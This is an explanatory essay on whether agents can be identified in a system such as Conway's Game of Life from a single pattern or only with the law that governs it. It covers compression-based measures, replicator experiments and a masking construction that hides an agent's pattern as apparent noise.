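# Identifying agents in a system: from the pattern alone or from the laws that generate it

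## What does it mean to find an agent in a system?

An agent is something that acts on its surroundings towards a goal. People and animals are the usual examples, and philosophers, biologists and computer scientists dispute whether a bacterium, a thermostat or a program also counts. Most theories start with the agents already picked out. Game theory, for instance, starts with a list of players and what each one wants. Identifying agents means starting with a complete but unlabelled physical description of a system and working out which parts of it, if any, are agents. That description can be the arrangement of the system at one instant, a recording of how the arrangement changed, or the law by which any arrangement would change. Researchers disagree about how much of this information the task requires.

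Researchers disagree about the definition of an agent. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) takes from earlier literature the view that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. Biehl adds that being an entity is not enough, since a soap bubble also holds together as a unit. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-part definition, drawn largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adjusts its actions according to them.

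### A grid with no labels

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) illustrates the problem with a grid of black and white cells, where nothing shows which cells form an agent or what it might want. Oesterheld needed an answer because preference utilitarianism asks people to satisfy preferences, and nobody can add up the preferences of agents they have not found. He proposes a formula that gives every pattern a probability for each goal it might have. The image he adapted shows what hobbyists call a breeder, a machine that leaves a trail of smaller machines as it travels. Knowing the name helps a viewer predict how the pattern will grow, but it doesn't help determine whether anything in the pattern has a goal.

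The picture comes from a cellular automaton, a toy universe of cells that all change value together, step by step, under one rule. Biehl chose universes like this because their laws are the same practically everywhere, so nobody can build in an agent by giving it special physics.

We can define four recurring terms precisely using Oesterheld's notation. A cellular automaton has a set of cells C, a finite set S of values that a cell can take, and a function d. A *state* s assigns a value to every cell at one moment. A *pattern*, which Oesterheld calls a "structure", assigns values only to a chosen set of cells. The *law* is the function d, which takes any state s to its successor d(s). A *history* is the sequence of states that the system actually passes through, where h(0) is the starting state and h(n) = d(h(n − 1)) for n ≥ 1.

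John Conway's Game of Life, which he devised in 1970, is the best-known example. It uses an unbounded square grid of cells, each of which is live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Enthusiasts abbreviate this law as B3/S23, for birth on three and survival on two or three.

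Here are five live cells over four steps of that law:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 4 the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right. This shape is called the glider, and on an otherwise empty grid it travels diagonally forever. The cells stay in place and only switch on and off, and gliders appear nowhere in the law. Few people would call the glider an agent, but it is a small, fully understood example of a thing that persists while the cells composing it change.

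### Four grades of evidence

At a minimum, an observer has a single pattern, such as the five cells at step 0. Without knowing the law, the observer cannot tell from these cells whether they will travel down and to the right, travel the other way, freeze or vanish.

A recorded history is better, because the observer can see the thing travel and keep its shape. But the recording doesn't show what would have happened if something had stood in the way. Suppose the observer already knows that the law depends only on a cell's own value and its number of live neighbours. Such a law covers 18 cases, because a cell can be live or dead and can have anything from zero to eight live neighbours. In the history of a lone glider, dead cells never have more than five live neighbours, and live cells always have between one and four. Ten cases occur and eight never do, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 laws that differ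 only in those eight cases and would all have produced the same recording. One of them is HighLife (B36/S23), where a dead cell with six live neighbours also comes alive.

Looking at many histories of the same system, from different starting points, fills in some of the missing cases and is closer to how people would examine a strange creature in practice. Oesterheld suggests putting an odd organism into several environments and watching what it does to each. If some quantity goes up every time, the organism may be pursuing it. He cautions that entropy goes up in nearly every environment, with or without the organism, so an increase in entropy doesn't show that the organism wants it.

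The strongest grade is the law itself, together with the pattern. From these the observer can work out what the system would do in any surroundings at all, including those that never arose. A statement of what would have happened in circumstances that did not occur is a counterfactual, and the law yields every one of them, at least over any fixed number of steps. (Questions about whether something will *ever* happen are harder. The Game of Life can run any computer program, and for that reason no general method decides whether a given pattern will ever appear.)

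The grades are ordered by what one can derive from each. A law and a starting state give a history, many starting states give many histories, and any history contains patterns. Reasoning in the other direction always involves a guess. But even the top grade does not identify the agent. Biehl observes that the laws of physics are the same in a volume of space that contains a human and in one that does not, yet the two volumes still seem to differ, since the one with the human is much more dangerous. An observer who has the law can compute whatever follows from any pattern, but must still know what to look for in the results.

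### Telling an agent from being one

The four grades concern whether an observer can tell that something is an agent, which is a separate question from what makes it one. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point with an example that also applies here: the best player at a poker table can lose through bad luck. Winnings over a season are a reliable sign of skill, but skill does not consist in winnings, because a bad shuffle can make a player lose without making them less skilled.

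An observer might learn to identify agents from still pictures almost without error, even if agency consists in something no still picture contains. Conversely, agency might consist entirely in how a system's parts are arranged, even if nobody could recognise that arrangement without watching the system work. So whether a detector can identify agents from patterns alone does not settle what agency is.

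Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance connects the two questions. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from its make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, as people do when they predict the ring of an alarm clock without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery inside. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's thesis is that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in abundance from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, being predictable in this way is all there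 is to having beliefs and desires, and successful prediction is also how one finds out about them.

One objection is that the method works on anything. Dennett raises it with the example of a lectern, which one could credit with a strong desire to stay where it is. He answers that this doesn't help anyone predict what the lectern will do, because everyone already knew it would stay put and the desire was made up afterwards to fit. He also considers Martians who can calculate all human movements from physics alone, which amounts to the fourth grade of evidence in full. They could predict every motion of a stockbroker's finger as he dials in an order for 500 shares. If that were all they saw, Dennett argues, they would miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. For him this regularity is a perfectly objective fact. Observers can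 choose whether to try the intentional stance, but its success doesn't depend on their choice.

### Measuring a pattern without the law

Dennett's test requires behaviour, and so at least a history. Some properties of a pattern depend only on the pattern itself, and the most important here is complexity. Reading a grid row by row, with 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, gives a string of bits, x. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on some fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Changing the computer changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. The further K(x) falls below the length of x, the more compressible x is.

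Take grids of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, which make strings of a million bits.

- For a blank grid, the program is a short loop that prints 0 a million times. Writing the number one million takes 20 bits and the loop takes few more, so K(x) is tiny.
- If the grid repeats one tile of ten by ten cells, the program must also contain the tile, which adds at most 100 bits. K(x) is still a few hundred bits on any ordinary machine.
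- If a coin flip decided each cell, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than a plain list of the million results.

The last claim follows from counting programs. A program that lists a string's bits always produces the string, so K(x) can exceed the string's length by at most a constant. But there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that at least a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᶜ of all n-bit strings have a complexity of n − c or more. For c = 20, this means that fewer than one grid in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits.

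No procedure computes K(x) for every x. We can't simply run all programs up to about the length of x and keep the shortest one that prints it, because some programs never stop and, by Turing's halting theorem, no general test identifies them (*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, 2020). *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) describes how to approximate K(x) from above by running every program shorter than x for a set number of steps and taking the length of the shortest one that has printed x by then. This bound never rises as the number of steps increases, and it eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to predict when it will or to recognise that it has. Finding a short program for a grid therefore proves that the grid is compressible, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it isn't. For example, the output of an ordinary random-number generator looks like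 coin flips, even though a few lines of code produce all of it.

### Form, or form under a law

K(x) depends only on the string and the computer, not on whether the cells obey B3/S23 or some other law. This is not a defect if agency shows in the form of a pattern, and there is a good case that it does. To act on its surroundings, an agent needs parts that register what is outside and parts that respond, and these must be present when it acts. Under a law like Life's, the next state depends only on the present state, so two exact copies of a pattern in identical surroundings will behave identically forever. Whatever distinguishes an agent from a random scatter of cells must therefore already be in the arrangement. Similarly, a biologist can tell that a dead specimen had eyes without having seen it look at anything.

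The opposing view is that agency is a relation between a pattern and a law. The argument from copies assumes that both copies obey the same law. Under different laws, the same cells may crawl, freeze or fly apart. Acting, perceiving and steering towards a goal all concern what leads to what, and a pattern at one instant leads to nothing without a law. On this view, the biologist relies on her knowledge of what a lens does to light when she interprets the form, and she would understand little about an eye from a universe with different optics.

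Someone who thinks the pattern alone identifies an agent can answer that everyone lives under the same physical laws, so the dependence on laws makes no difference in practice. That may well be right about whether a pattern is good evidence of an agent, but it concedes that the pattern alone doesn't make something an agent. It also doesn't help an observer find agents in an unlabelled grid whose law they don't know.

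Some recent papers debate a different question, whether agency depends on the observer. Abel and colleagues hold that each part of their four-part definition requires a choice that the system doesn't determine: where to draw the boundary, which variables to use in tracing causes, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes of behaviour count as adapting. Under some choices, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the perspective and no longer an objective feature of the system. Their objection doesn't apply to dependence on the law, because two observers who know the law will agree about what the cells do next, whatever their interests. Agency could therefore be relative to a law and still be as objective as mass. But the choices that Abel and colleagues list are a difficulty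 whether agents are identified from the pattern alone or from the law, since an observer who knows the full state and the full law must still decide which cells to count as the agent and which as its surroundings.

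## Can compressibility pick out an agent from a single pattern?

Dennett later proposed a test for whether a pattern is really there in some data or only imagined by an observer. The test needs neither a law nor a history. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates it with six pictures, or frames, of 900 black or white dots each. The same program printed all six by drawing five black bars with white gaps between them and then adding noise, a little in some frames and a lot in others. Transmitting a frame as a list of its dots, which Dennett calls the bit map, always takes 900 bits. For a frame with little noise, describing the bars and then listing the dots that don't fit takes fewer bits. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in the data if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anybody finds that description.

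Noise limits how far such a pattern can be compressed. If each dot has a one in four chance of being flipped, the best code for the exceptions takes about 730 bits, which leaves about 170 bits to describe the bars. If the chance is one in two, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing. This is the case in Dennett's sixth frame, where nobody can see the bars. He knows that his program drew them, but he is reluctant to speak of a pattern that nobody could discern even in principle.

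If agents are organised things, and organised things have short descriptions, one could search for agents in a single grid by looking for its compressible parts. Dennett, however, treats a single frame as showing only part of a much larger world, and he compares rival descriptions by imagining two people who use them to bet on the next dot. If both get rich, he counts both patterns as real. The philosopher McAllister finds two criteria in Dennett. One is economy of description, and the other is projectability, which means that the pattern continues to hold in data nobody has looked at yet. Projectability can't be tested when the data are one complete grid, because there are no further dots to predict.

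Prediction matters even more when Dennett turns to agents. He imagines a huge pattern in the Game of Life that plays chess against itself. He cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal computer would take about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen 3 kilometres across with cells a millimetre wide. Someone who knows that the pattern plays chess can work out White's best move, and so predict roughly what trillions of cells will do over a few hundred thousand steps. Dennett calls the scale of this compression "stupendous".

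It isn't compression in the sense of K, though. A program can store the starting state, the law and the number of steps, and compute everything else, so

K(h(0), h(1), …, h(n)) ≤ K(h(0)) + 2 log₂ n + c,

where the constant c covers the law. The chess reading doesn't have to make this description any shorter. What it saves is the labour of running the law, at the price of some mistakes. It also requires the observer to know which stream of gliders stands for which move, and that depends on how such machines work under B3/S23. Dennett concedes that the dots would almost certainly mean nothing to anyone who had no idea that such a configuration could exist. His criterion doesn't mention the law, but the descriptions he relies on for agents already use it.

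Millhouse (2021) suggests a different criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a system as having a given pattern. If the pattern is well instantiated, a short program can compute the interpretation. Here the program would take in cells and return chess positions. This criterion doesn't depend on betting, but someone still has to think of chess before applying it, and finding chess positions doesn't by itself identify a player.

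Dennett also shows that very different processes can produce nearly the same bars. He made a second set of frames by scattering dots around five centre lines, then applying a filter that gives small groups of dots their majority colour until the blurry bands had hard edges. A careful observer can still tell the two sets apart, because the filtered edges are more often a dot or so out of place. Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore the difference and call both sets bar code. That seems right for describing pictures, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a thing acts, because that question is about the process.

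### Why no value of K marks an agent

The bars are compressible, but nobody considers them an agent, so compressibility alone isn't enough to identify one. There is also a short proof that agents have no characteristic amount of complexity between that of wallpaper and that of noise.

Let a be the pattern of an agent on N cells, read as a string of bits, and let K(a) = m. If m is less than N, let x be the pattern made by tossing a coin for each of the first m cells and leaving the other N − m cells dead. If m is N or more, let x be a grid full of noise.

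- K(x) can't be much more than m. A program can contain the m coin tosses as they are, followed by an instruction to print N − m zeros. This gives K(x) ≤ m + 2 log₂ N + c.
- K(x) is almost never much less than m. Short programs are so scarce that fewer than one sequence of tosses in a million gives a K(x) below m − 20.

K(x) and K(a) thus differ by at most a few dozen bits, apart from the constant. Any test that uses only K and the size of the grid will give both patterns the same result, unless it depends on differences that small. A test that sensitive would be useless, because changing the universal computer also shifts K by a constant.

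For a grid of 100 by 100 cells, K is tiny if the grid is blank, about 10,000 if it is all noise, and about 5,000 if the top half is noise and the bottom half is blank. If the grid instead holds a machine that everyone agrees is an agent, and the machine's shortest description takes 5,000 bits, K is again about 5,000.

A further problem is that K is uncomputable, so anyone measuring an actual grid usually substitutes the output size of an ordinary compression program. Zenil and Adams (2023), in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, give the digits of π as an example where this substitute fails. A statistical compressor looks for blocks that occur unusually often. It finds none in π if the digits are as evenly mixed as mathematicians believe, even though a short program can print as many digits as needed.

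### Measures meant to separate structure from noise

K is highest for coin flips, which is not what most people mean by complexity. Several theorists have tried to do better.

Charles Bennett's proposal, logical depth, starts from the observation in *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) that organised objects in nature contain evidence of a long causal history. If the shortest program for an object is its most plausible explanation, then that program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) makes this exact by defining the depth of x at significance b as the shortest running time of any program that prints x and cannot be compressed by more than b bits. The compression condition rules out programs that merely list an orderly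 x, because such a list would itself be compressible.

Blank grids are shallow on this definition because a loop prints them quickly. Noise is shallow too, because no explanation of it is better than a list of its cells, and a list also prints quickly. The half-noise grid is shallow for both reasons. An example of a deep grid is one with 10,000 cells, each matched to a different program and live if that program stops within a trillion steps. A short program can print this grid, but presumably only very slowly.

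Depth is good evidence that a long process produced a pattern, because a quick process is very unlikely to turn a shallow pattern into a deep one. But the table of stopping programs is deep and doesn't do anything. If a machine computed and printed the table, the printout may well be deeper than the machine. Depth also counts the steps of the reference computer, which need not be related to the law of the grid. Finally, depth can be very sensitive to the choice of b. Antunes and his co-authors construct a sequence of strings for which raising b by one bit can change the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function.

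Sophistication instead splits a description of a string x into a regular part and a random part. The regular part describes a set S of strings that contains x, which takes K(S) bits. The random part specifies which member of S is x, which takes about log₂|S| bits. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) for which the two parts together are about as short as K(x). Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, summarise it as the complexity of the set in which x is a "generic" member. Noise is a generic member of the set of all grids, which is very easy to describe. The half-noise grid is a generic member of the set of all grids with a blank bottom half, which is nearly as easy to describe. Both score close to zero, so sophistication rules out the rival in the proof above.

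Unfortunately, sophistication leaves out the agent's structure as well. Suppose the shortest program for an agent's pattern has k bits and finishes within 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Let S be the set of everything that k-bit programs print within 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Describing S takes only the numbers k and 10¹⁰⁰ and a few instructions. S has at most 2ᵏ members, so picking out the agent's pattern takes at most k more bits. If we allow the total to exceed k by a few dozen bits, the agent's sophistication is therefore only a few dozen bits, and the whole plan of the machine is counted as random. Effective complexity, from Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, uses the same split but lets people restrict in advance which sets are allowed. They can choose which regularities matter and so make sure that the plan of a machine counts. But the result depends on their choice, and removing one cell from a machine barely changes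 its regularities, although in Life one wrong cell can wreck it.

Assembly theory, which comes from biochemistry, defines an object's assembly index as the smallest number of steps needed to build it from basic pieces, when anything already built can be reused. For strings, a step joins two pieces end to end. ABABABAB has an index of 3, since one can build AB, then ABAB, then the whole. A blank string of 10,000 cells needs at most 16 joins, because joining a piece to itself doubles its length. Noise has almost nothing to reuse. Counting the possible recipes shows that nearly every string of 10,000 coin flips needs more than 600 joins, and nearly every half-noise string more than 300. So the index, like K, is highest for noise. Assembly theorists respond by also asking how many copies of the object exist, since chance is unlikely to make the same complicated thing many times. This is a sensible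 way to look for signs of life, but it requires information about the surroundings that the pattern doesn't contain. The digits of π are a problem for this measure too, because the index detects only repeated pieces. Kumar and colleagues write that measures of this kind are either uncomputable or fail to capture what people mean by complexity.

A photographic negative gets past every one of these measures. Put a single glider on a grid whose edges wrap around, then swap live and dead cells everywhere. A program for the negative is the program for the original plus an instruction to flip each bit, so K, depth and sophistication barely change, and the assembly index doesn't change at all. Under B3/S23 the original glider travels forever. In the negative, all live cells but one have at least four live neighbours and die at the first step, and the last one dies at the second. (The same holds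 for any quick, reversible scrambling of the cells, for which one could also write a matching scrambled law.)

The scores above are for a whole grid, but picking out an agent requires scoring the grid's parts. A computer can score all of the roughly 25.5 million rectangles in a grid of 100 by 100 cells, but agents need not be rectangular, and the grid has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sets of cells. Biehl reviews information-based filters that highlight gliders without a prior description of one. However, these filters work on recorded runs and give each cell a number at each step. They don't provide a rule for deciding whether a glider that leaves a collision is one of those that entered it. Compression, too, may be more useful for comparing runs, as Giulio Ruffini does with a regulated and an unregulated run of a system.

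### Compressed size as an alarm

In one large experiment, compression did detect something lifelike, programs that copy themselves. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 (2¹⁷) random programs of 64 bytes each. Their language, BFF, has ten instructions, and most byte values do nothing. Instructions and data share one tape, so a program can overwrite itself and whatever is next to it. In each epoch, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result for a limited number of steps and cuts it in two again. Although nothing rewards a program for doing well, in many runs a program eventually appears that copies itself over its partner, and the copies spread.

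To detect when this happened, the team defined the high-order entropy of a string x of n bytes as H(x) − K(x)/n. H(x) is the Shannon entropy of the bytes, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte using only how common each byte value is. K(x)/n is the average number needed when the encoding can use any regularity in the string. The difference measures how many bits per byte are saved by using the relations between bytes. It is near zero for noise, where both terms are about 8, and for a blank soup, where both are about 0. It is large when copies of one varied string fill the soup, because H(x) stays high while K(x)/n falls almost to zero. In place of K(x), the team used the size of the string after compression with brotli, a standard text compressor.

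High-order entropy jumped within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs with the same settings. Replicators were rarely there from the start, since only 3 of the 1,000 runs showed a jump within 128 epochs. When the team added one hand-written replicator to the soup, 22% of runs showed a jump that early. They also tagged every byte with its origin, about 8 million tags in all. In the run they studied closely, the number of distinct tags collapsed just as high-order entropy rose, and they traced the tags back to one tape at epoch 2,355. They never saw replicators arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although a hand-written one of 60 bytes could take over the soup.

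The measure detected copying on a massive scale. A soup that is half random bytes followed by half zeros scores about 0.98, just below 1, the value that one of the team's analyses treats as the mark of a transition. Copies of an inert random string would score between 5 and 6. The team could infer replicators from a high score because they had written the language and knew that only the programs in the soup make copies.

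Two years later, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the first, found that compressed size had shown the takeover of the soup but not the arrival of the first replicator. Its new detector runs each program beside a tape of noise, then runs whatever is now on the second tape beside fresh noise, and continues for five generations. It runs nine such chains, counts how many of the 64 bytes are consistently preserved, and classes the program as a replicator if the count is 48 or more. The detector therefore uses the law in full, and tests each program in surroundings it never had in the soup.

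With this detector, Knierim and colleagues found that the first replicator appears after about 2.5 million interactions on average, or 5 million programs tested. They also cancelled every interaction that combined copied pieces beyond a set limit. Replicators still arose but no longer took over, so a test based on compressed size would have missed them. The results also undercut part of the 2024 paper's explanation, which credited the programs' changes to themselves and each other. Drawing fresh random programs from a mix richer in instructions produced a replicator after 450,000 tries. Even a detector that uses the law can make mistakes. One program kept 56 of its bytes in place while shifting itself along by two positions each time, and would eventually have destroyed its own copying code.

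A replicator is only a stand-in for an agent, and probably one that is easy to detect, because copying leaves repeats that compressors find, and an agent that exists only once doesn't leave those repeats.

### Judging by appearance

Kumar and colleagues replaced formulas with a vision model. CLIP, a neural network trained on captioned images, turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), which builds on this work, gives the cosine of the angle between the two lists as one measure of similarity. In one kind of search, Kumar and colleagues adjust a simulated world until a picture of it scores well against a phrase such as "a caterpillar". In a world of coloured particles, caterpillars appeared only when there were at least 1,000 particles.

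In another search, they ran all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 laws in which a cell's next value depends only on its current value and its number of live neighbours, as in the Game of Life. They compared each picture with the most similar earlier picture from the same run, and ranked the laws by how much novelty each kept producing. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%.

"Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models" ran its simulated worlds on laws that were known beforehand, but CLIP received only pictures of them. It detected resemblance to things that people photograph and caption, so the caterpillar's score doesn't depend on whether it can crawl. The paper also searched for a law that would produce "one cell" followed by "two cells", and it describes the result as a law that enables self-replication. But a law that fades out one blob and draws two others in its place would score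 just as high.

This method also depends on how someone chooses to draw the states. Dennett makes the same point about his frames, where the noisier bars would look random to anybody if they were written out as hexadecimal digits. Seen from far enough away to fit into view, the self-reproducing Life machine would look like a hazy glow, like a galaxy, and a vision model would presumably classify it that way too.

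### When the work of an agent looks like noise

The errors so far mostly come from finding too much, but an agent can also produce patterns in which no outsider could find anything. In *The Physical Limits of Communication*, Lachmann, Newman and Moore consider a sender who has a fixed average amount of energy for each message and wants to send as much information as possible. If the sender puts the electromagnetic field into state i with probability pᵢ, each message carries −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ of information. This is also the formula for thermodynamic entropy, so maximising it for a fixed average energy is a familiar problem in physics. In the solution, the average number of photons with energy ε in a given mode is 1/(e^(βε) − 1), where β is set by the average energy per message. This is the spectrum of a black body, an ideal object that glows purely because it is hot.

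A receiver who doesn't know the code therefore can't distinguish the best possible message from black-body radiation. Looking harder for regularities doesn't help, because any regularity would waste capacity. Lachmann and colleagues call this a thought experiment and don't show how to build such a transmitter. They add that a broadcast to unknown listeners would have a different spectrum that is easy to distinguish from ordinary black-body radiation.

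*Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) replies that a perfect black body would stand out in the sky, because almost no natural light source is one. Even a star that began as pure hydrogen makes heavier elements, which leave dark lines in its spectrum. This reply is good, but it relies on knowing how stars work. Practical proposals for finding signals also rely on knowledge of natural processes. According to *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021), a spectral line must be technological if it is narrower than thermal motion would make it in any gas that could emit it.

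*Exbodiment* (2024) recommends looking for complicated objects instead of signals, and suggests that a piano on the surface of Mars would be conclusive. One photograph of it would surely be enough, because we know a fair amount about what wind, rock and ice can do on Mars, and they can't make a piano. The piano would be evidence of a builder somewhere, but it would not be an agent itself.

### Purpose as doing little else

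Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, applies a standard of economy to what a system does. He notes that people tend to speak of purposes when that seems simpler than describing the mechanism. Given a supposed purpose, he suggests checking whether the system does much that is irrelevant to it. His example compares two cellular automata with a single row of cells, where each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. Here are the first four rows of each, starting from one black cell:

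```
rule 254               rule 30
. . . # . . .          . . . # . . .
. . # # # . .          . . # # # . .
. # # # # # .          . # # . . # .
# # # # # # #          # # . # # # #
```

The patterns produced by rule 254 and rule 30 both widen by one cell on each side at every step. If someone built one of them to get a steadily expanding pattern, rule 254 is the better guess, because rule 30 also fills the inside with an intricate texture that the purpose doesn't require. A stronger version of this idea is that a system serves a purpose if it is the smallest system that achieves it.

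Wolfram himself raises the main difficulty, which is that ordinary engineered systems are far from the smallest possible, although he expects more advanced technology to get closer. Animals would do badly on this test too. A motionless block in Life would do well because, much like Dennett's lectern, it does nothing irrelevant to the purpose of staying where it is. Wolfram accepts that nobody can ultimately tell from looking at a system whether someone made it for a purpose. His comparison also needs the rules, or at least several rows of their output, because the last row on the left, seven black cells side by side, could equally have come from rule 204, under which no cell ever changes.

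## Can the same pattern be an agent under one law and arbitrary under another?

Patterns that seem to do much more than a row of seven black cells depend on the law in the same way. The glider is the easiest to check by hand.

### One glider under three laws

Put the glider's live cells at (1,0), (2,1), (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2), where the first number is the column and the second is the row, counting from the top. Here are the cells with a border of dead ones, and beside them each cell's number of live neighbours:

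```
cells              live neighbours
. . . . .          0 1 1 1 0
. . # . .          0 1 1 2 1
. . . # .          1 3 5 3 2
. # # # .          1 1 3 2 2
. . . . .          1 2 3 2 1
```

Under Life, the dead cells (0,1) and (1,3) have three live neighbours and come alive. The live cells (2,1), (1,2) and (2,2) have two or three and survive, while (1,0) and (0,2) have only one and die. The result is {(0,1), (2,1), (1,2), (2,2), (1,3)}, the next shape in the glider's cycle.

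Under a law called Seeds (B2/S), a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly two live neighbours, and no live cell survives. After one step, the glider's five cells are replaced by five others, {(2,0), (3,1), (3,2), (0,3), (2,3)}, which don't form a glider. After another step, there are seven live cells. Under a law with no births and no deaths (B/S012345678), the glider stays where it is forever.

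```
Life               Seeds              frozen law
. . . . .          . . . . .          . . . . .
. . . . .          . . . # .          . . # . .
. # . # .          . . . . #          . . . # .
. . # # .          . . . . #          . # # # .
. . # . .          . # . # .          . . . . .
```

Life is unusual among similar laws in turning a glider into another glider. These laws set a cell's next state from its current state and its number of live neighbours, which gives 18 cases and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible laws. Eight of the cases occur in a glider and the empty space around it: dead cells with 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 live neighbours, and live cells with 1, 2 or 3. Each case controls different cells, so the laws turn the glider into 2⁸ = 256 different states. Only two of these states are lone gliders, the one that Life produces and the original, unmoved.

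### A replicator that depends on one cell

Seeds and the frozen law have little in common with Life, so one might think that only a drastic change of law matters. HighLife (B36/S23) differs from Life in just one of the 18 cases, a dead cell with six live neighbours. Gliders travel in the same way under both laws, but these twelve cells don't behave the same way:

```
start              after one step
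. . # # #          . . . . # . .
. # . . #          . . . # # # .
# . . . #          . . # # . # #
# . . # .          . # # . # # .
# # # . .          # # . # # . .
                   . # # # . . .
                   . . # . . . .
```

The first step is the same under Life and HighLife. The dead cell in the centre then has six live neighbours, so at the second step HighLife fills it and Life leaves it dead. No other cell differs at that step.

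Under HighLife, the pattern is a replicator. According to *OCA:HighLife/Replicator* on LifeWiki, an online encyclopedia of cellular automata, there are two copies after 12 steps, four after 36, and in general 2ⁿ after 12(2ⁿ − 1), spaced evenly along a diagonal. The number doesn't double every 12 steps because copies that would land on the same spot cancel each other.

Under Life, the same twelve-cell pattern spreads to 80 live cells by step 21 and then collapses without ever copying itself. From step 23 on, only eight blinkers remain, which are rows of three cells that flip between horizontal and vertical forever.

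The butterfly, a smaller pattern of eight cells, diverges even sooner because it already contains a dead cell with six live neighbours. Under HighLife it becomes the replicator in two steps, but under Life, according to LifeWiki's *Butterfly*, it ends after 33 steps as two beehives, six-cell rings that never change. An observer who sees only the butterfly can't tell whether it will fill a diagonal with copies or turn into two beehives.

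### Hiding an agent behind a mask

Both examples place a particular pattern under different laws. A more general construction takes any agent and almost any other pattern, and produces a law under which that pattern does everything the agent did.

Let D be a law on a grid of N cells, and let a be a full state that contains an agent and its surroundings. Let k, the mask, be any fixed string of N bits. Write s ⊕ k for the state that results from flipping s wherever k has a 1. Flipping twice changes nothing, so s ⊕ k ⊕ k = s. Now define a new law:

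D′(s) = D(s ⊕ k) ⊕ k

In words, D′ removes the mask, applies the old law and puts the mask back. The claim is that if a passes through the history h(0), h(1), h(2), … under D, then a ⊕ k passes through h(0) ⊕ k, h(1) ⊕ k, h(2) ⊕ k, … under D′. This is true at the start, because h(0) = a. If it is true at step n, the next state is

D′(h(n) ⊕ k) = D(h(n) ⊕ k ⊕ k) ⊕ k = D(h(n)) ⊕ k = h(n + 1) ⊕ k,

so it is also true at step n + 1, and therefore at every step.

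A ring of four cells is too small to contain an agent, but it shows the mechanism. Under D, each cell takes the value of the cell to its left, so a single live cell travels round the ring. With the mask k = 0110, the law D′ shifts every value one place to the right, then flips the second and fourth cells.

| Step | 1000 under D | 1110 (masked) under D′ | 1000 (unmasked) under D′ |
|---|---|---|---|
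| 0 | 1000 | 1110 | 1000 |
| 1 | 0100 | 0010 | 0001 |
| 2 | 0010 | 0100 | 1101 |
| 3 | 0001 | 0111 | 1011 |
| 4 | 1000 | 1110 | 1000 |

Flipping the two middle bits turns each entry in the third column into the entry beside it in the second. The last column shows the original pattern under the new law, and the single travelling cell no longer appears.

The match also holds for histories that did not occur. If someone flips a cell in the masked world, the masked run continues exactly as the original would have after the same flip, apart from the mask. So if an agent under D would have avoided an obstacle that never appeared, its masked counterpart would have avoided the masked obstacle. In this respect the construction is stronger than Hilary Putnam's argument that one can read any computation into a rock, because his argument matches only the states that actually occurred.

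Suppose coin tosses decide k. Then a ⊕ k is equally likely to be any of the 2ᴺ possible patterns, whatever a was. The one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break without the key, relies on the same fact. A detector that examines a single pattern will therefore classify the masked agent as an agent exactly as often as it does pure noise. If it rejects nearly all noise, it will miss nearly all masked agents. Conversely, the unmasked agent evolves under D′ as a random scatter of cells does under D, with the mask applied, so its careful arrangement no longer achieves anything.

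### What the mask costs

D′ counts as a law under Oesterheld's definition, which doesn't require laws to be local. If D is Life, D′ is still local, since each cell's next value depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. But the rule varies from cell to cell.

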